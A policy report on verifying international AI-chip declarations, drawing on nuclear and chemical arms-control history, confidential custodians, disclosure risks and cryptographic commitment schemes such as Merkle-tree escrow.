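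Western governments had seen the equipment being moved and held up ratification. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the coastal units' weapons and to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of equipment beyond the Urals. The dispute lasted about seven months and lost Moscow some goodwill, but Moscow kept most of what it had moved. A chip treaty signed by only some countries would leave the same loophole, and chips are much easier to ship than tanks. In the months before the baseline inventory, a company could transfer its newest machines to a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement, and its declaration would still be true.

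### Baker's record of what inspectors caught and missed

Baker reviewed more than fifty years of nuclear agreements and compared the strongest monitoring system of each kind with its weaker predecessors. He found no known major failures in the strongest systems, which caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted.

The early IAEA inspections did much worse. They followed the 1972 model agreement that contains the submarine clause, and they concentrated on the facilities that a state had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while these agreements were in force, and the inspections didn't reveal them in time. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these inspections, although Iraq came close in 1990, when it prepared to extract uranium from inspected reactor fuel before the war stopped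 it.

According to experts whom Baker cites, negotiators accepted such a large gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and tell the IAEA. They also thought that most countries could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities on their own, and that states would never allow inspectors to go wherever they liked. Iraq proved the first assumption wrong, and technology made the second less true.

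After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires states to report more and lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice. Baker notes that it is nearly untested, because hardly any state under it is known to have pursued a bomb. The exception is Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspected sites that other countries had helped them identify, and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Even with these wider powers, checking that declarations are complete is slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol for undeclared material or activities.

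Baker ends with what he calls qualified optimism about AI. He argues that most of the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would resemble those that nuclear inspectors managed, provided that governments first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a modest system they can extend later. His argument concerns what states would accept at sites inspectors can reach. It is less reassuring about undeclared chips, because the early nuclear inspections missed undeclared facilities.

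### What honest declarations had in common

| Declaration | Had the state already changed its policy? | Could inspectors count the items? | Did both sides inspect each other? | How accurate was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear, to 1991 | No | Only at declared sites | No | False |
| Soviet Union, biological, from 1987 | No | No | No inspections | False |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely accurate, disputed from 2014 |
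| Conventional forces in Europe, 1990 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly accurate, after large transfers |
| Long-range missiles, 1991 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No known major falsehood |
| South Africa, nuclear, 1991 | Yes | Yes, with production records | No | Apparently accurate |
| North Korea, nuclear, 1992 | No | Partly | No | False |
| Libya, chemical, 2004 | Mostly | Yes | No | Incomplete |
| Syria, chemical, 2013 | No | Only at declared sites | No | False |

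The Soviet Union is in this table as both a reliable declarer and a liar, so national character explains little. It joined the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly built an enormous programme. From 1987 members of the ban exchanged information about their laboratories, and the Soviet Union left the weapons work out of its returns, though in the same years it was giving the United States the locations of its missiles. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological programme had continued. The treaty had no inspections, and a state can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small vial, so rivals could not check compliance by counting stocks.

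The clearest pattern is that states told the truth about weapons they had already decided to give up. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, so it had almost nothing to lose by declaring them truthfully. North Korea and Syria joined treaties under pressure, still wanted what they were supposed to declare, and left some of it out. This is discouraging for a chip treaty, because no government has decided it can do without AI chips.

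START is a more useful precedent because both sides kept thousands of weapons. Hiding a dozen missiles would have gained either side very little, and both could accept an honest count because it left them well armed. North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Syria were under outright bans, where even a small hidden stock would have mattered a great deal. The only allegation of serious secret cheating that Baker found under the three most closely inspected American–Russian treaties also concerned a ban, the one on intermediate-range missiles. The comparison is imperfect, since the two superpowers also had the best satellites and spies, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that the strictest limits on AI reward false declarations most.

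Each superpower had a reason to admit the other's inspectors, because refusing them would have meant losing its own access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties and found that states inspect each other in 95% of bilateral arrangements. Multilateral treaties rely much more on international staff, because hundreds of countries can't easily inspect one another. A chip treaty between the United States and China could copy START, but Malaysia or Brazil would have little to inspect in return.

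International inspectors also depend on governments being willing to accuse each other. Any member of the chemical weapons ban may demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no member demanded one of Syria in the ten years that inspectors doubted its declaration. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to demand inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically.

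### Nobody can count undiscovered lies

These cases can't show how often states lie, because an undetected lie looks the same as a true declaration. For example, suppose investigators have shown 5 of 100 declarations to be false. The actual number of false declarations would be 10 if investigators catch half of them, but 50 if they catch only a tenth.

The same problem affects Baker's finding about the strongest systems. His record omits any violation that inspectors missed and nobody else exposed, so a mediocre system could also show no known failures if few states had tried to cheat it. There are also few known attempts, and a system that caught 70% of violations would have about a one in three chance of catching three out of three.

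Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a well-kept nuclear secret, but gives two reasons to think such secrets are rare. States that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know, because secret weapons can't deter anyone, and new leaders often reveal what old ones hid. The first reason is weaker for chips, because a government could use a secret cluster to break into rivals' networks or design better weapons without revealing it.

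The fall of a government allows a rare, unplanned check of its past declarations. After governments fell in East Germany, the Soviet Union, Libya and Syria, their successors found or admitted weapons that the old declarations had left out. The search of Iraq after 2003, however, largely confirmed its last denial that it had banned weapons. Fallen governments are not a fair sample, because many were at war or bankrupt, and China and the United States have had no such check since they acquired nuclear weapons. The share of false declarations among fallen governments would therefore be a poor estimate of how often either country would lie about chips.

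### How chips differ from weapons

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an undeclared sarin rocket proves a violation because sarin has no civilian use. Chips have many civilian uses, so an undeclared rack may belong to a hospital that did not know about the treaty. Nuclear material is a closer comparison because reactors also need it, so inspectors count all of it, whatever its purpose. The equivalent for chips is to declare every cluster above a threshold, as the MIRI draft requires.

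In most of these cases the government or its armed forces owned the weapons, and a few officials could decide what the declaration would say. Private companies own most AI chips, so a government would need their cooperation to hide the chips and their records to declare them truthfully. Civilian nuclear power gives some reassurance, since private operators in many countries account for their fuel and report it through their governments. But there are far fewer fuel operators than chip owners, and most have worked under licences and inspections from the start.

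AI chips also change much faster than the weapons states declared in the past. The superpowers kept the same types of missile for decades and declared hundreds or thousands of them, whereas Nvidia ships millions of AI chips a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of six months to two years. Delays like those in the historical cases would matter more for chips. The world learned of Libya's shells after seven years and of Syria's after twelve, and a hidden cluster would have finished its work long before then.

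The hardest difference to overcome between nuclear material and chips is that making chips leaves no physical record of how many were made. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, edited by Göttsche and Glaser, argues that inspectors in countries with nuclear weapons would need "nuclear archaeology", the reconstruction of past production from what it left behind. For example, neutrons change the graphite in a reactor, so scientists can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made decades after it shut down. Leftover particles exposed North Korea in the same way. A chip factory holds no such trace of the wafers it has processed, and if someone removes 5,000 chips from a data hall, the hall shows only that it once had power and cooling.

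For past chip production, inspectors would therefore have to rely on documents. They would have an advantage over the inspectors in Iraq and Syria, where the governments ran the secret plants themselves, because some of the documents may be held in other countries. The invoices for a shipment of chips to China, for example, may be in Taiwan or California. But companies routinely delete old records, and no treaty yet requires them to keep these. If the sales records for 2023 are lost before negotiations begin, no laboratory test could replace them.

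## Could a neutral custodian keep declarations confidential?

The invoices that could expose a false chip declaration are themselves commercial secrets. A body holding every chip maker's sales records and every owner's declaration would know who had bought which chips, when and for which building, which is more than any company in the industry knows. A neutral custodian would keep these files confidential and release only what the parties had agreed to. Whether firms and states would use one depends on who runs it, who else can read the files and how well similar bodies have protected theirs.

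### How a confidential filing would work

Suppose Tern Compute, the invented firm with 10,000 H100s in three buildings, has to declare them under a treaty. It fills in two forms for its own government. One gives each building's address and the models, quantities and serial numbers of its chips, and the other names the customers who use them. The government keeps the customer form and forwards the other to the custodian. Chip makers send their sales records straight to the custodian for comparison with the declaration, so Tern's government can't alter both.

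The custodian checks the declared serial numbers against the sellers' records. It then tells the other states whether the declarations from Tern's country match, and roughly how much computing capacity the country holds, without mentioning Tern. Once a year it publishes a total that is too old and too broad to help Tern's competitors much.

Tern would also want to know when the custodian could disclose information from its file. A sensible trigger would be a mismatch that Tern failed to explain. If some of the chips in Nvidia's records were missing from Tern's declaration, the custodian could give the firm 30 days to account for them. If Tern didn't, the custodian would give inspectors only the chips' serial numbers and last known address. Firms would have one more reason to be accurate, because a false declaration would put their secrets at risk.

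The parties could instead vote on each release, but under the MIRI draft the United States and China could each veto one. The IAEA's Board of Governors does decide by vote, and in November 2025 it asked the agency's head to report quarterly on Iran's uranium stockpile, including its quantities and locations (IAEA 2026). Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, so Iran had reason not to want an accurate list of locations to circulate.

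### What nuclear and chemical inspectors promise

Under its model inspection agreement, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not share what it learns with any state, organisation or person except its 35-country Board and staff who need it for their work. It can publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors only if the Board and the states concerned agree.

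A state can also keep especially sensitive design information within its borders and let inspectors examine it there. Tern could likewise keep its floor plans in a safe at the data centre for inspectors to read on visits. American nuclear companies can ask their regulator, the NRC, not to send such documents to the IAEA. They have to give reasons, and the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

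States can reject individual inspectors, which protects them against spies but also lets them remove the inspectors who know most. Iran did this in September 2023, when it barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency tells the public very little about any one country. FDD (2017), an American think tank, contrasts the agency's detailed annual report on inspections with the short statement it publishes. For 2024, the agency concluded that material in selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers had stayed in peaceful use or had left inspection as their agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A chip custodian could likewise publish its conclusion without the numbers behind it.

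The chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the OPCW to give each staff position a written description of what its holder may read. The OPCW must also give a state 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about its territory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and the organisation stores files, where possible, in a form that doesn't identify the facility. In a chip register, an analyst might see "site 4417" while someone else held the list of addresses.

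The OPCW (2017) applies the annex through a policy with three classes of confidential information: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The state that supplies a document chooses its class. One example of Highly Protected information is a list of a company's customers with the quantity sold to each, which is nearly what a chip maker would have to give a custodian. Inspectors can usually read such documents at the plant and leave them there. They must not record sensitive information they see by accident, and they may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind.

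For a chip treaty, though, the OPCW's rules have a large gap. The annex requires the organisation to share declarations routinely with all member states, however the declarations are classified. A chemical company's figures may therefore be secret from the public and its competitors but available to 193 governments. The IAEA's rules are closer to what a chip owner would want, at least on paper.

Neither body offers a firm much recourse after a leak. The chemical annex allows the organisation to discipline staff and, in serious cases, to lift their immunity from prosecution. But it exempts the organisation itself from liability, so Tern could not sue it for lost business. A chip treaty could set up a compensation fund, which might reassure firms more than additional secrecy rules would.

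### Business information under US export law

American exporters already give commercial secrets to the US government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from publishing what firms submit in licence applications unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest, and it exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests. The protection probably extends to the monthly shipment reports that began in December 2026, though Congress wrote it mainly for licences.

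The act protects firms' information from competitors and journalists much better than from the rest of the government. Agencies can share it to enforce the law. The chair or the senior opposition member of the responsible congressional committee can ask for it, and the full committee can publish it if it decides secrecy is against the national interest. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved about $61 billion of sales to Huawei and $42 billion to the Chinese chip maker SMIC in roughly five months. The figures were only totals, but each covered a single buyer.

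Other parts of the US government also influence what BIS does. WilmerHale notes that BIS described its November 2026 rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign operator that gave BIS confidential information could reasonably assume that they could see it too.

### What has leaked, and what was lost

The best-known attack on an inspectorate was a failed attempt to hack the OPCW. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian officers who had parked a hired car beside its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent that had poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. The Dutch expelled the men, who carried diplomatic passports, and said they had not got into the network. Russia said the trip was routine.

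A year later, somebody leaked an internal OPCW engineering assessment of a chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, which Russia then used to dispute the organisation's conclusions. In 2020 an inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The leak embarrassed the organisation but exposed no company's secrets.

In 2012 hackers took the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts from an old IAEA server and published them. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported a more damaging loss, in which Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. The IAEA confirmed in 2025 that Iran had held such documents. A similar theft from a chip custodian could show a state which of its hidden sites inspectors suspected, giving it time to empty them.

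In a 2021 letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran also complained that leaks and unauthorised access had been a critical challenge for two decades. In one leak, in December 2020, Reuters obtained a confidential report on Iran's plan to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges at its Natanz plant, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info after report leaked*, 2020). Iran's envoy said that over 190 countries could read such reports on the agency's internal site and that the agency had denied being the source of the leaks, which implied that one of those countries was responsible (*Iran to legally pursue leak of IAEA confidential report, envoy says*, 2020). The agency had only about 170 members at the time, and Iran had an interest in discrediting it, but the envoy was right that the risk of a leak grows with the number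 of readers.

If each government with access independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given file in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 2% when two governments can read the file, 30% when a board of 35 governments can, and 82% when 170 member governments can. A chip custodian could probably do more for secrecy by reducing the number of governments that see each file than by improving its physical security.

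Hackers have breached national agencies too. In 2006 attackers working through Chinese servers broke into BIS's network so deeply that the agency replaced hundreds of computers, though officials said they had no evidence of stolen data. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS. A worldwide chip register would be a more valuable target than either, because intelligence services could use it to locate their rivals' largest computers and stock traders could use it to learn Nvidia's sales before the company announced them.

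### Who could hold the files?

**A national regulator** would learn the most, including customers' names, because it could order firms to answer. It also has the best tools for finding undeclared chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs records, electricity data and bank reports of unusual purchases of AI hardware. According to the legal database Indian Kanoon, India's chemical weapons law similarly has one national authority collect firms' data, protect it and check that declarations are complete.

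But a regulator answers to a government that may not want undeclared chips to be found. The Straits Times reports that data centres accounted for 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. A Malaysian official who found 5,000 undeclared chips would put some of that investment at risk. And no rival state would trust an American or Chinese regulator to report on its own government's chips.

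**An international secretariat** would need to learn less, since customers' names could stay within each country. National courts generally can't compel it to hand over files, because international bodies have legal immunity. Governments could more easily get information through its staff, who come from member states and often go back to work for them. A government could reward an employee for leaking information with a good job years later, without paying a bribe.

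How well a secretariat could check that declarations were complete would depend on what information it received. With only the list of declared chips, it could check little more than the arithmetic. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge of chip imports into a region far beyond what its declared sites need, which a secretariat could do with customs data from many countries. This method misses chips that a country makes itself and older chips already there. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a data centre that appears in no chip maker's records. They also suggest checking building plans for hidden rooms, though firms would have to trust the secretariat with the plans.

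A custodian that appears neutral can secretly be under a foreign government's control, so a neutral state or an audit firm might seem safer than it is to a company that distrusts both Washington and Beijing. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Journalists exposed the ownership in 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about it since 1993.

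A neutral custodian can also come under pressure from any country where it stores copies of its records. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, kept records at a centre in the United States. The US Treasury subpoenaed them after the attacks of September 2001, and the public learned of this only in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing its European traffic in the United States. A chip custodian in Geneva with a backup in Virginia would be exposed to the same kind of subpoena.

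Audit firms are good at matching invoices to assets, and one that already audited Tern would see its purchase ledger. But their other clients can create conflicts of interest. In 2023 it emerged that a PwC Australia partner who had advised the government in confidence on new laws against tax avoidance by multinationals had shared the plans with colleagues, who used them to win business from the companies affected. An audit firm holding chip declarations would probably be advising some of the declarers' competitors.

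Two rivals that exchanged declarations directly would need no custodian, so there would be no intermediary to bribe. They would also check each other's declarations more closely than anyone else would, using satellites and spies that no secretariat has. New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, worked this way. Each side gave the other detailed data twice a year, including a unique identifier for every missile, while the public saw only a few totals for each country.

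Under direct exchange, a state gives its declaration to the party from whom it most wants to keep secrets. That was tolerable for missiles, which both governments owned and neither sold. But companies own most chips, and an American cloud provider would fear that Beijing might pass its figures to Chinese competitors. Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil would not see the declarations unless the two powers chose to share them.

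| Custodian | What it learns | Who could compel or bribe it | Can it check completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Everything, including customers | Its own government, legislature and large firms | Well for private firms, not for its own government |
| International secretariat | Sites, chips and serial numbers | Member states, through staff and budget | Only with sellers' records and customs data |
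| Neutral state or audit firm | Whatever declarers send | Courts and spies where it keeps files, and paying clients | Poorly, except against a client's own accounts |
| Direct exchange between rivals | Everything the other side declares | Nobody in the middle | Best for large sites, using national intelligence |

The most workable arrangement would probably combine these approaches. Firms would file with their national regulators, which would pass the files, without customers' names, to a small secretariat. The secretariat would compare them with sellers' records, while the United States and China would exchange national totals and monitor each other independently. Each body could then catch some of the others' failures, but more people would handle the data.

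Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), propose that two states build a data centre, with each inspecting its hardware and software, and use it to run calculations on secret information without either seeing the other's inputs. This could reduce the need to trust people. The centre is designed mainly to check how states use AI chips, and the researchers think it could be built within a few years of serious effort. It could also compare sellers' lists with owners' lists and report only the mismatches. No such centre exists yet, and each state would have to be satisfied that the other had not tampered with it.

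### Publishing less

A published total can reveal an individual firm's holdings when few firms contribute to it. Suppose a country's only owners of AI chips are Heron Cloud with 42,000 H100s, Marl Systems with 25,000 and Tern with 10,000, and the custodian publishes the national total of 77,000. If Heron and Marl share their figures, they can subtract their combined 67,000 from the total and learn that Tern has 10,000. Marl can do this alone if Heron has already told investors its figure.

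If the next quarter's total rises to 83,000 and neither Heron nor Marl has bought anything, they know that Tern has added 6,000 chips. The custodian could prevent this by publishing something vaguer.

| What the custodian publishes | What Heron and Marl can work out about Tern |
|---|---|
| The exact total, 77,000 | It has 10,000 chips |
| The total to the nearest 10,000, which is 80,000 | It has between 8,000 and 18,000 |
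| A band, 50,000 to 100,000 | It has at most 33,000 |
| An exact regional total of 137,000, including 60,000 chips owned by unknown firms elsewhere | It has at most 70,000 |
| The exact total, a year late | How many chips it had last year |

Rounding hides Tern's purchase, since 83,000 also rounds to 80,000. But in the quarter when the published figure rises to 90,000, Heron and Marl learn that the total has passed 85,000 and can infer that Tern's holdings have passed 18,000. A custodian that published more often would reveal more of these crossings.

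The standard test statistical agencies use to decide whether a total is too revealing assumes that the second-largest contributor will subtract its own figure from the total to estimate the largest contributor's. They withhold the total if that estimate would be too close. Here Marl would subtract 25,000 from 77,000 and conclude that Heron had at most 52,000, which is 24% too high. An agency that required the estimate to be at least 15% too high would publish the total. If Tern had only 2,000 chips, Marl's estimate would be 44,000, less than 5% too high, and the agency would withhold the total. The test assumes that contributors don't share information, so it wouldn't protect Tern if Heron and Marl combined their figures.

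Withholding one country's total may not keep it confidential. If the custodian published a regional total and figures for every other country in the region, anyone could find the missing number by subtraction, so the custodian would have to withhold a second country's figure as well. Subtraction can also expose a state's military chip holdings when its national total is published alongside its commercial total.

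Bands already work in chemical declarations. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain chemicals with large commercial uses, such as phosgene, reports its output only as a range, for instance 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000. Such wide ranges are acceptable because inspectors mainly need to know which plants to visit. They would work less well for chips, because a site in a band from 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could grow almost tenfold without changing its entry. Owners should therefore give the custodian exact numbers, which it could convert into bands for everyone else.

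Civilian plutonium offers a precedent for publishing rounded national totals. In the late 1990s, nine countries agreed to publish their stocks every year, rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms. Rounding can hide up to 50 kilograms, enough for about six bombs, but the figures still show whose stocks are growing. The scheme is voluntary, and China stopped reporting after publishing its figures for 2016.

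Delaying publication suits firms better than states. If the custodian published totals a year late, any model Tern had trained on its new chips would probably be on sale before the total revealed the purchase. But outside researchers would also be a year late in noticing a figure that looked wrong. Regional totals would make outside checks harder too. Adding Malaysia's chips to Singapore's and Thailand's would shield their operators, but nobody outside the custodian could tell which of the three countries had under-reported.

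### Which reasons for hiding would remain?

Confidential custody is most useful against commercial rivalry. If neither Heron nor Tern's landlord nor its chip supplier can see Tern's file, they can't use the figures to take a sale from Tern or raise its rent. Custody also gives customers' secrets some protection, provided the customer form stays with the national regulator. Confidentiality won't make firms file if they have no other reason to, as Europe's low rate of data-centre reporting suggests.

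A custodian's confidentiality does little for an owner of smuggled chips. The custodian's main check, matching serial numbers with sellers' records, is also the most likely to show that a chip was meant for somebody else. The custodian could promise never to tell prosecutors, but that would amount to a permanent amnesty. Without that promise, the owner would be better off not declaring the chips.

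A neutral custodian cannot keep a firm's declaration from the firm's own government if the firm has to file through that government. A Chinese company that files through Beijing, for example, would reveal its figures to the Chinese government before they reached a custodian in Geneva. A Malaysian operator worried about Washington would be better protected, because it could file with a secretariat outside American jurisdiction. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security might learn much of the same information from the records that the operator's American suppliers now have to keep.

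Confidentiality can't persuade a state that means to exceed the limit to declare truthfully, and it may even help that state hide chips. If Tern's declaration were public, a technician in the rented hall across town could see that the hall was missing from it. With a secret register, she can't tell that anything is wrong and may never think to report it, so the custodian would have to approach her. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with employees, since a determined government might stop them from making contact themselves. An interviewer could ask staff at every large operator which buildings they had worked in, then compare the answers with the register without revealing which buildings were on it.

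## Can a declaration be fixed now and revealed later?

Any custodian holds a file that somebody could steal, leak or subpoena. The owner can instead keep the file and hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the declaration without revealing them. When the owner reveals the declaration, perhaps years later, anyone who has the code can check that nothing in it has changed.

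### A list of sites for North Korea

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed such a scheme for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of sites and weapons early on, and had reason to insist because North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration was false. North Korea did not want to hand over what would become a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would write the whole list at the start but give the Americans only the code. It would then reveal the list entry by entry as the talks and inspections progressed.

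The code comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same text always produces the same string, and changing one digit produces a completely different string. The list stays secret because nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, and its author can't swap in a different list because nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string.

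### Turning a chip inventory into one code

Suppose Tern Compute commits to its inventory of 10,000 H100s. It writes one entry for each of its three sites and adds an empty fourth entry. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Contents | Code after hashing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First data centre, 6,000 H100s | 9f2c |
| 2 | Second data centre, 2,500 H100s | 41be |
| 3 | Rented hall, 1,500 H100s | d07a |
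| 4 | Nothing | 63e5 |

Tern draws a random number for each entry and hashes it together with the entry's text, which gives the codes in the table. It then hashes the codes in pairs, so entries 1 and 2 give b81d, and entries 3 and 4 give 2ac6. Hashing those together gives 70f3, which is all that Tern hands over. Cryptographers call this structure a hash tree, or Merkle tree.

Each entry includes a random number because chip counts are easy to guess. Tern has to show some of its other codes whenever it opens an entry. Without the random number, a rival who knew a hall's address and chip model could hash its entry with one chip, then two, and so on up to 100,000, until a result matched a code Tern had shown. A laptop could do that in under a second. With a 256-bit random number in the entry, the rival would also have to guess that number from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

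Philippe and colleagues would add another random number, supplied by the inspectors. Tern could not have known this number in advance, so including it proves that Tern wrote the entry after receiving it and is not presenting an old list as current.

To open the entry for the hall, Tern reveals the entry's text and random numbers, along with the codes 63e5 and b81d. The inspectors hash the entry and get d07a, combine that with 63e5 to get 2ac6, and combine that with b81d to get 70f3. If 70f3 matches the code they already hold, the entry was on the original list. They learn nothing about the other two sites.

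Proving one entry out of four takes two extra codes, one for each level of the tree. Doubling the list adds one level. A list of 1,024 (2¹⁰) entries has ten levels, so Tern would need to supply ten codes, or 320 bytes. A list of a million entries would need only 20 codes.

An entry can also have layers. In the North Korean design, the outer layer gives a site's type, coordinates and status, plus a code for an inner layer that lists what is there. Tern could reveal the hall's address in March and the number of chips in June, just before inspectors arrived to count them.

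### What opening 50 entries can reveal

Opening an entry proves only what the owner wrote, so inspectors still have to check it against the building. If they choose entries at random, they can learn a lot about the whole list from a few visits. Suppose a country commits to 1,024 entries and 5% of them are false. If inspectors open and check 50 random entries, the chance that all 50 are true is about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, so they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false entry.

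| Share of entries that are false | 10 checked | 50 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry in 1,024 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The length of the list hardly matters, and 50 checks would work almost as well on a million entries. But random checks are much better at finding many false entries than just one, and if each entry covers a whole site, one false entry could hide 50,000 chips. Smaller entries of equal size, such as one for every 100 chips, would help. Baker's outline of a chip-accounting treaty similarly aims only to verify that "not many" advanced chips are at undeclared locations.

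The inspectors have to choose which entries are opened, and only after they have received the code. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to open its list in its own order, starting with sites the Americans already knew about. If 5% of the 1,024 entries were false, a country that chose its own order could open 973 of them without revealing a false one.

Inspectors checking an entry should also test that the equipment works and look for tampering, rather than rely on labels. Avellar notes that the accused in the Supermicro smuggling case allegedly staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines already shipped to China. Avellar also suggests asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which could test an opened entry without a visit.

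Repeated checks gradually reveal the list. If inspectors open 50 random entries out of 1,024 every quarter, and the sites stay the same, they will have seen about 63% of the list after five years. This may suit a state that expects to trust its rival more by then, but it is less attractive to one that wants to keep its sites secret permanently.

The number of entries can also be revealing. A version of the scheme in the book by Göttsche and Glaser lets the owner add dummy entries, so the list's length gives only an upper limit on the number of real ones. But dummies weaken the checks. If half the entries were dummies, opening 50 would test only about 25 real ones, and the chance of finding a lie when 5% of the real entries were false would fall from 92% to 72%.

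### What the code cannot show

The code binds an owner to a list but doesn't show whether the list is true. If Tern had left the rented hall off its inventory, entry 3 would have been empty and the arithmetic would still have worked. Random checks wouldn't find the hall, because inspectors can only choose from what is on the list. Finding it would still take sales records, satellite images or an informant.

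An owner can also refuse to open an entry. A treaty could treat every refusal as a false entry, but a state might refuse in order to protect an intelligence site that it had declared honestly. Allowing a few refusals would make false entries much harder to catch. If a state with 5% false entries could decline two of the 50 requests without penalty, and used both to hide false entries, the chance of catching it would fall from 92% to 46%.

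Losing the random numbers would have the same effect as refusing, since nobody could match the entries to the code. An owner could claim to have lost them, so the treaty would have to make owners responsible for keeping them, much as tax law makes firms responsible for keeping receipts.

A state must also hand over only one code. If it committed to five different lists, it could wait to see what its rivals had discovered and then open the list that best fitted what they knew.

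A weakness in the hash function could have a similar result, because a state that could create two lists with the same code could later choose between them. Older functions have failed this way, including SHA-1, once a US government standard, under which researchers produced two different documents with the same code in 2017. Cryptographers had expected this for years, however, so a treaty body would probably have time to ask for new codes. Philippe and colleagues also suggest combining several hash functions, so that forging a list would require breaking all of them.

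### What a fixed list adds when inspectors find something

The North Korean design divides the map into 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile across, and gives every square its own place in the tree. Philippe and colleagues expect 100 to 200 sites, so nearly every square would hold a separate commitment that nothing is there. A similar grid over the contiguous United States would have about five million squares, and proving the contents of one would take 23 codes.

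If the Americans suspected a building, they would name its map square. North Korea would have to open the entry for that square, which would either list the site or state that there was none. A listed site could wait its turn for inspection. If the site was not listed, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. A chip treaty would have to limit these requests, because a rival that could ask about every square would soon know every declared site.

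Suppose that three years after Tern's commitment, inspectors find 1,500 undeclared H100s in the rented hall, and Nvidia's records show that it delivered them before Tern committed. Tern opens the entry for that square, which lists no chips. This shows that Tern left them out from the start, so it can't claim that it listed them and an official lost the page. Tern might still have forgotten the hall, but the inspectors have a reason to doubt the rest of its list.

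An open declaration given to inspectors on the first day would prove the same thing, but the escrow can bind a state that would not have agreed to give them a readable list so early.

The escrow also makes it harder for a liar to change its story under pressure, as Iraq did in 1995, because a state that had committed to a list could correct it only by showing that the original was false. A treaty could still reward corrections made before anyone asked. Philippe and colleagues suggest regular commitments, each covering the previous one, which would show whether a correction came before or after the inspectors' question.

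States and firms could also commit to a declaration before any treaty exists. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) argues that records fixed now could later help a state show where particular warheads had come from. Early commitments could be even more useful for chips, because so little other evidence of past production may survive. A firm that expected a treaty could still commit to a false list, but it would have to do so without knowing which sales records would eventually come out.

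### Tracking each item's history

Later work extends the idea from a list of sites to the history of each weapon. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a system that gives every American and Russian warhead a "passport", a record that gains a new row whenever somebody moves, services or dismantles the warhead. After each event, the owner sends the other country a code for the new row. Each row includes the code for the previous one, so nobody can alter an old row without breaking the chain of codes. At agreed intervals, each side can ask the other to reveal parts of a row, such as the location.

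The recipient can't read the rows, but it can check that they follow the treaty's rules. With each code, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof might show that the dates are in chronological order, that the location is on an agreed list and that a journey took a permitted length of time. If a blizzard delays a train, the owner marks the row as an exception and explains why.

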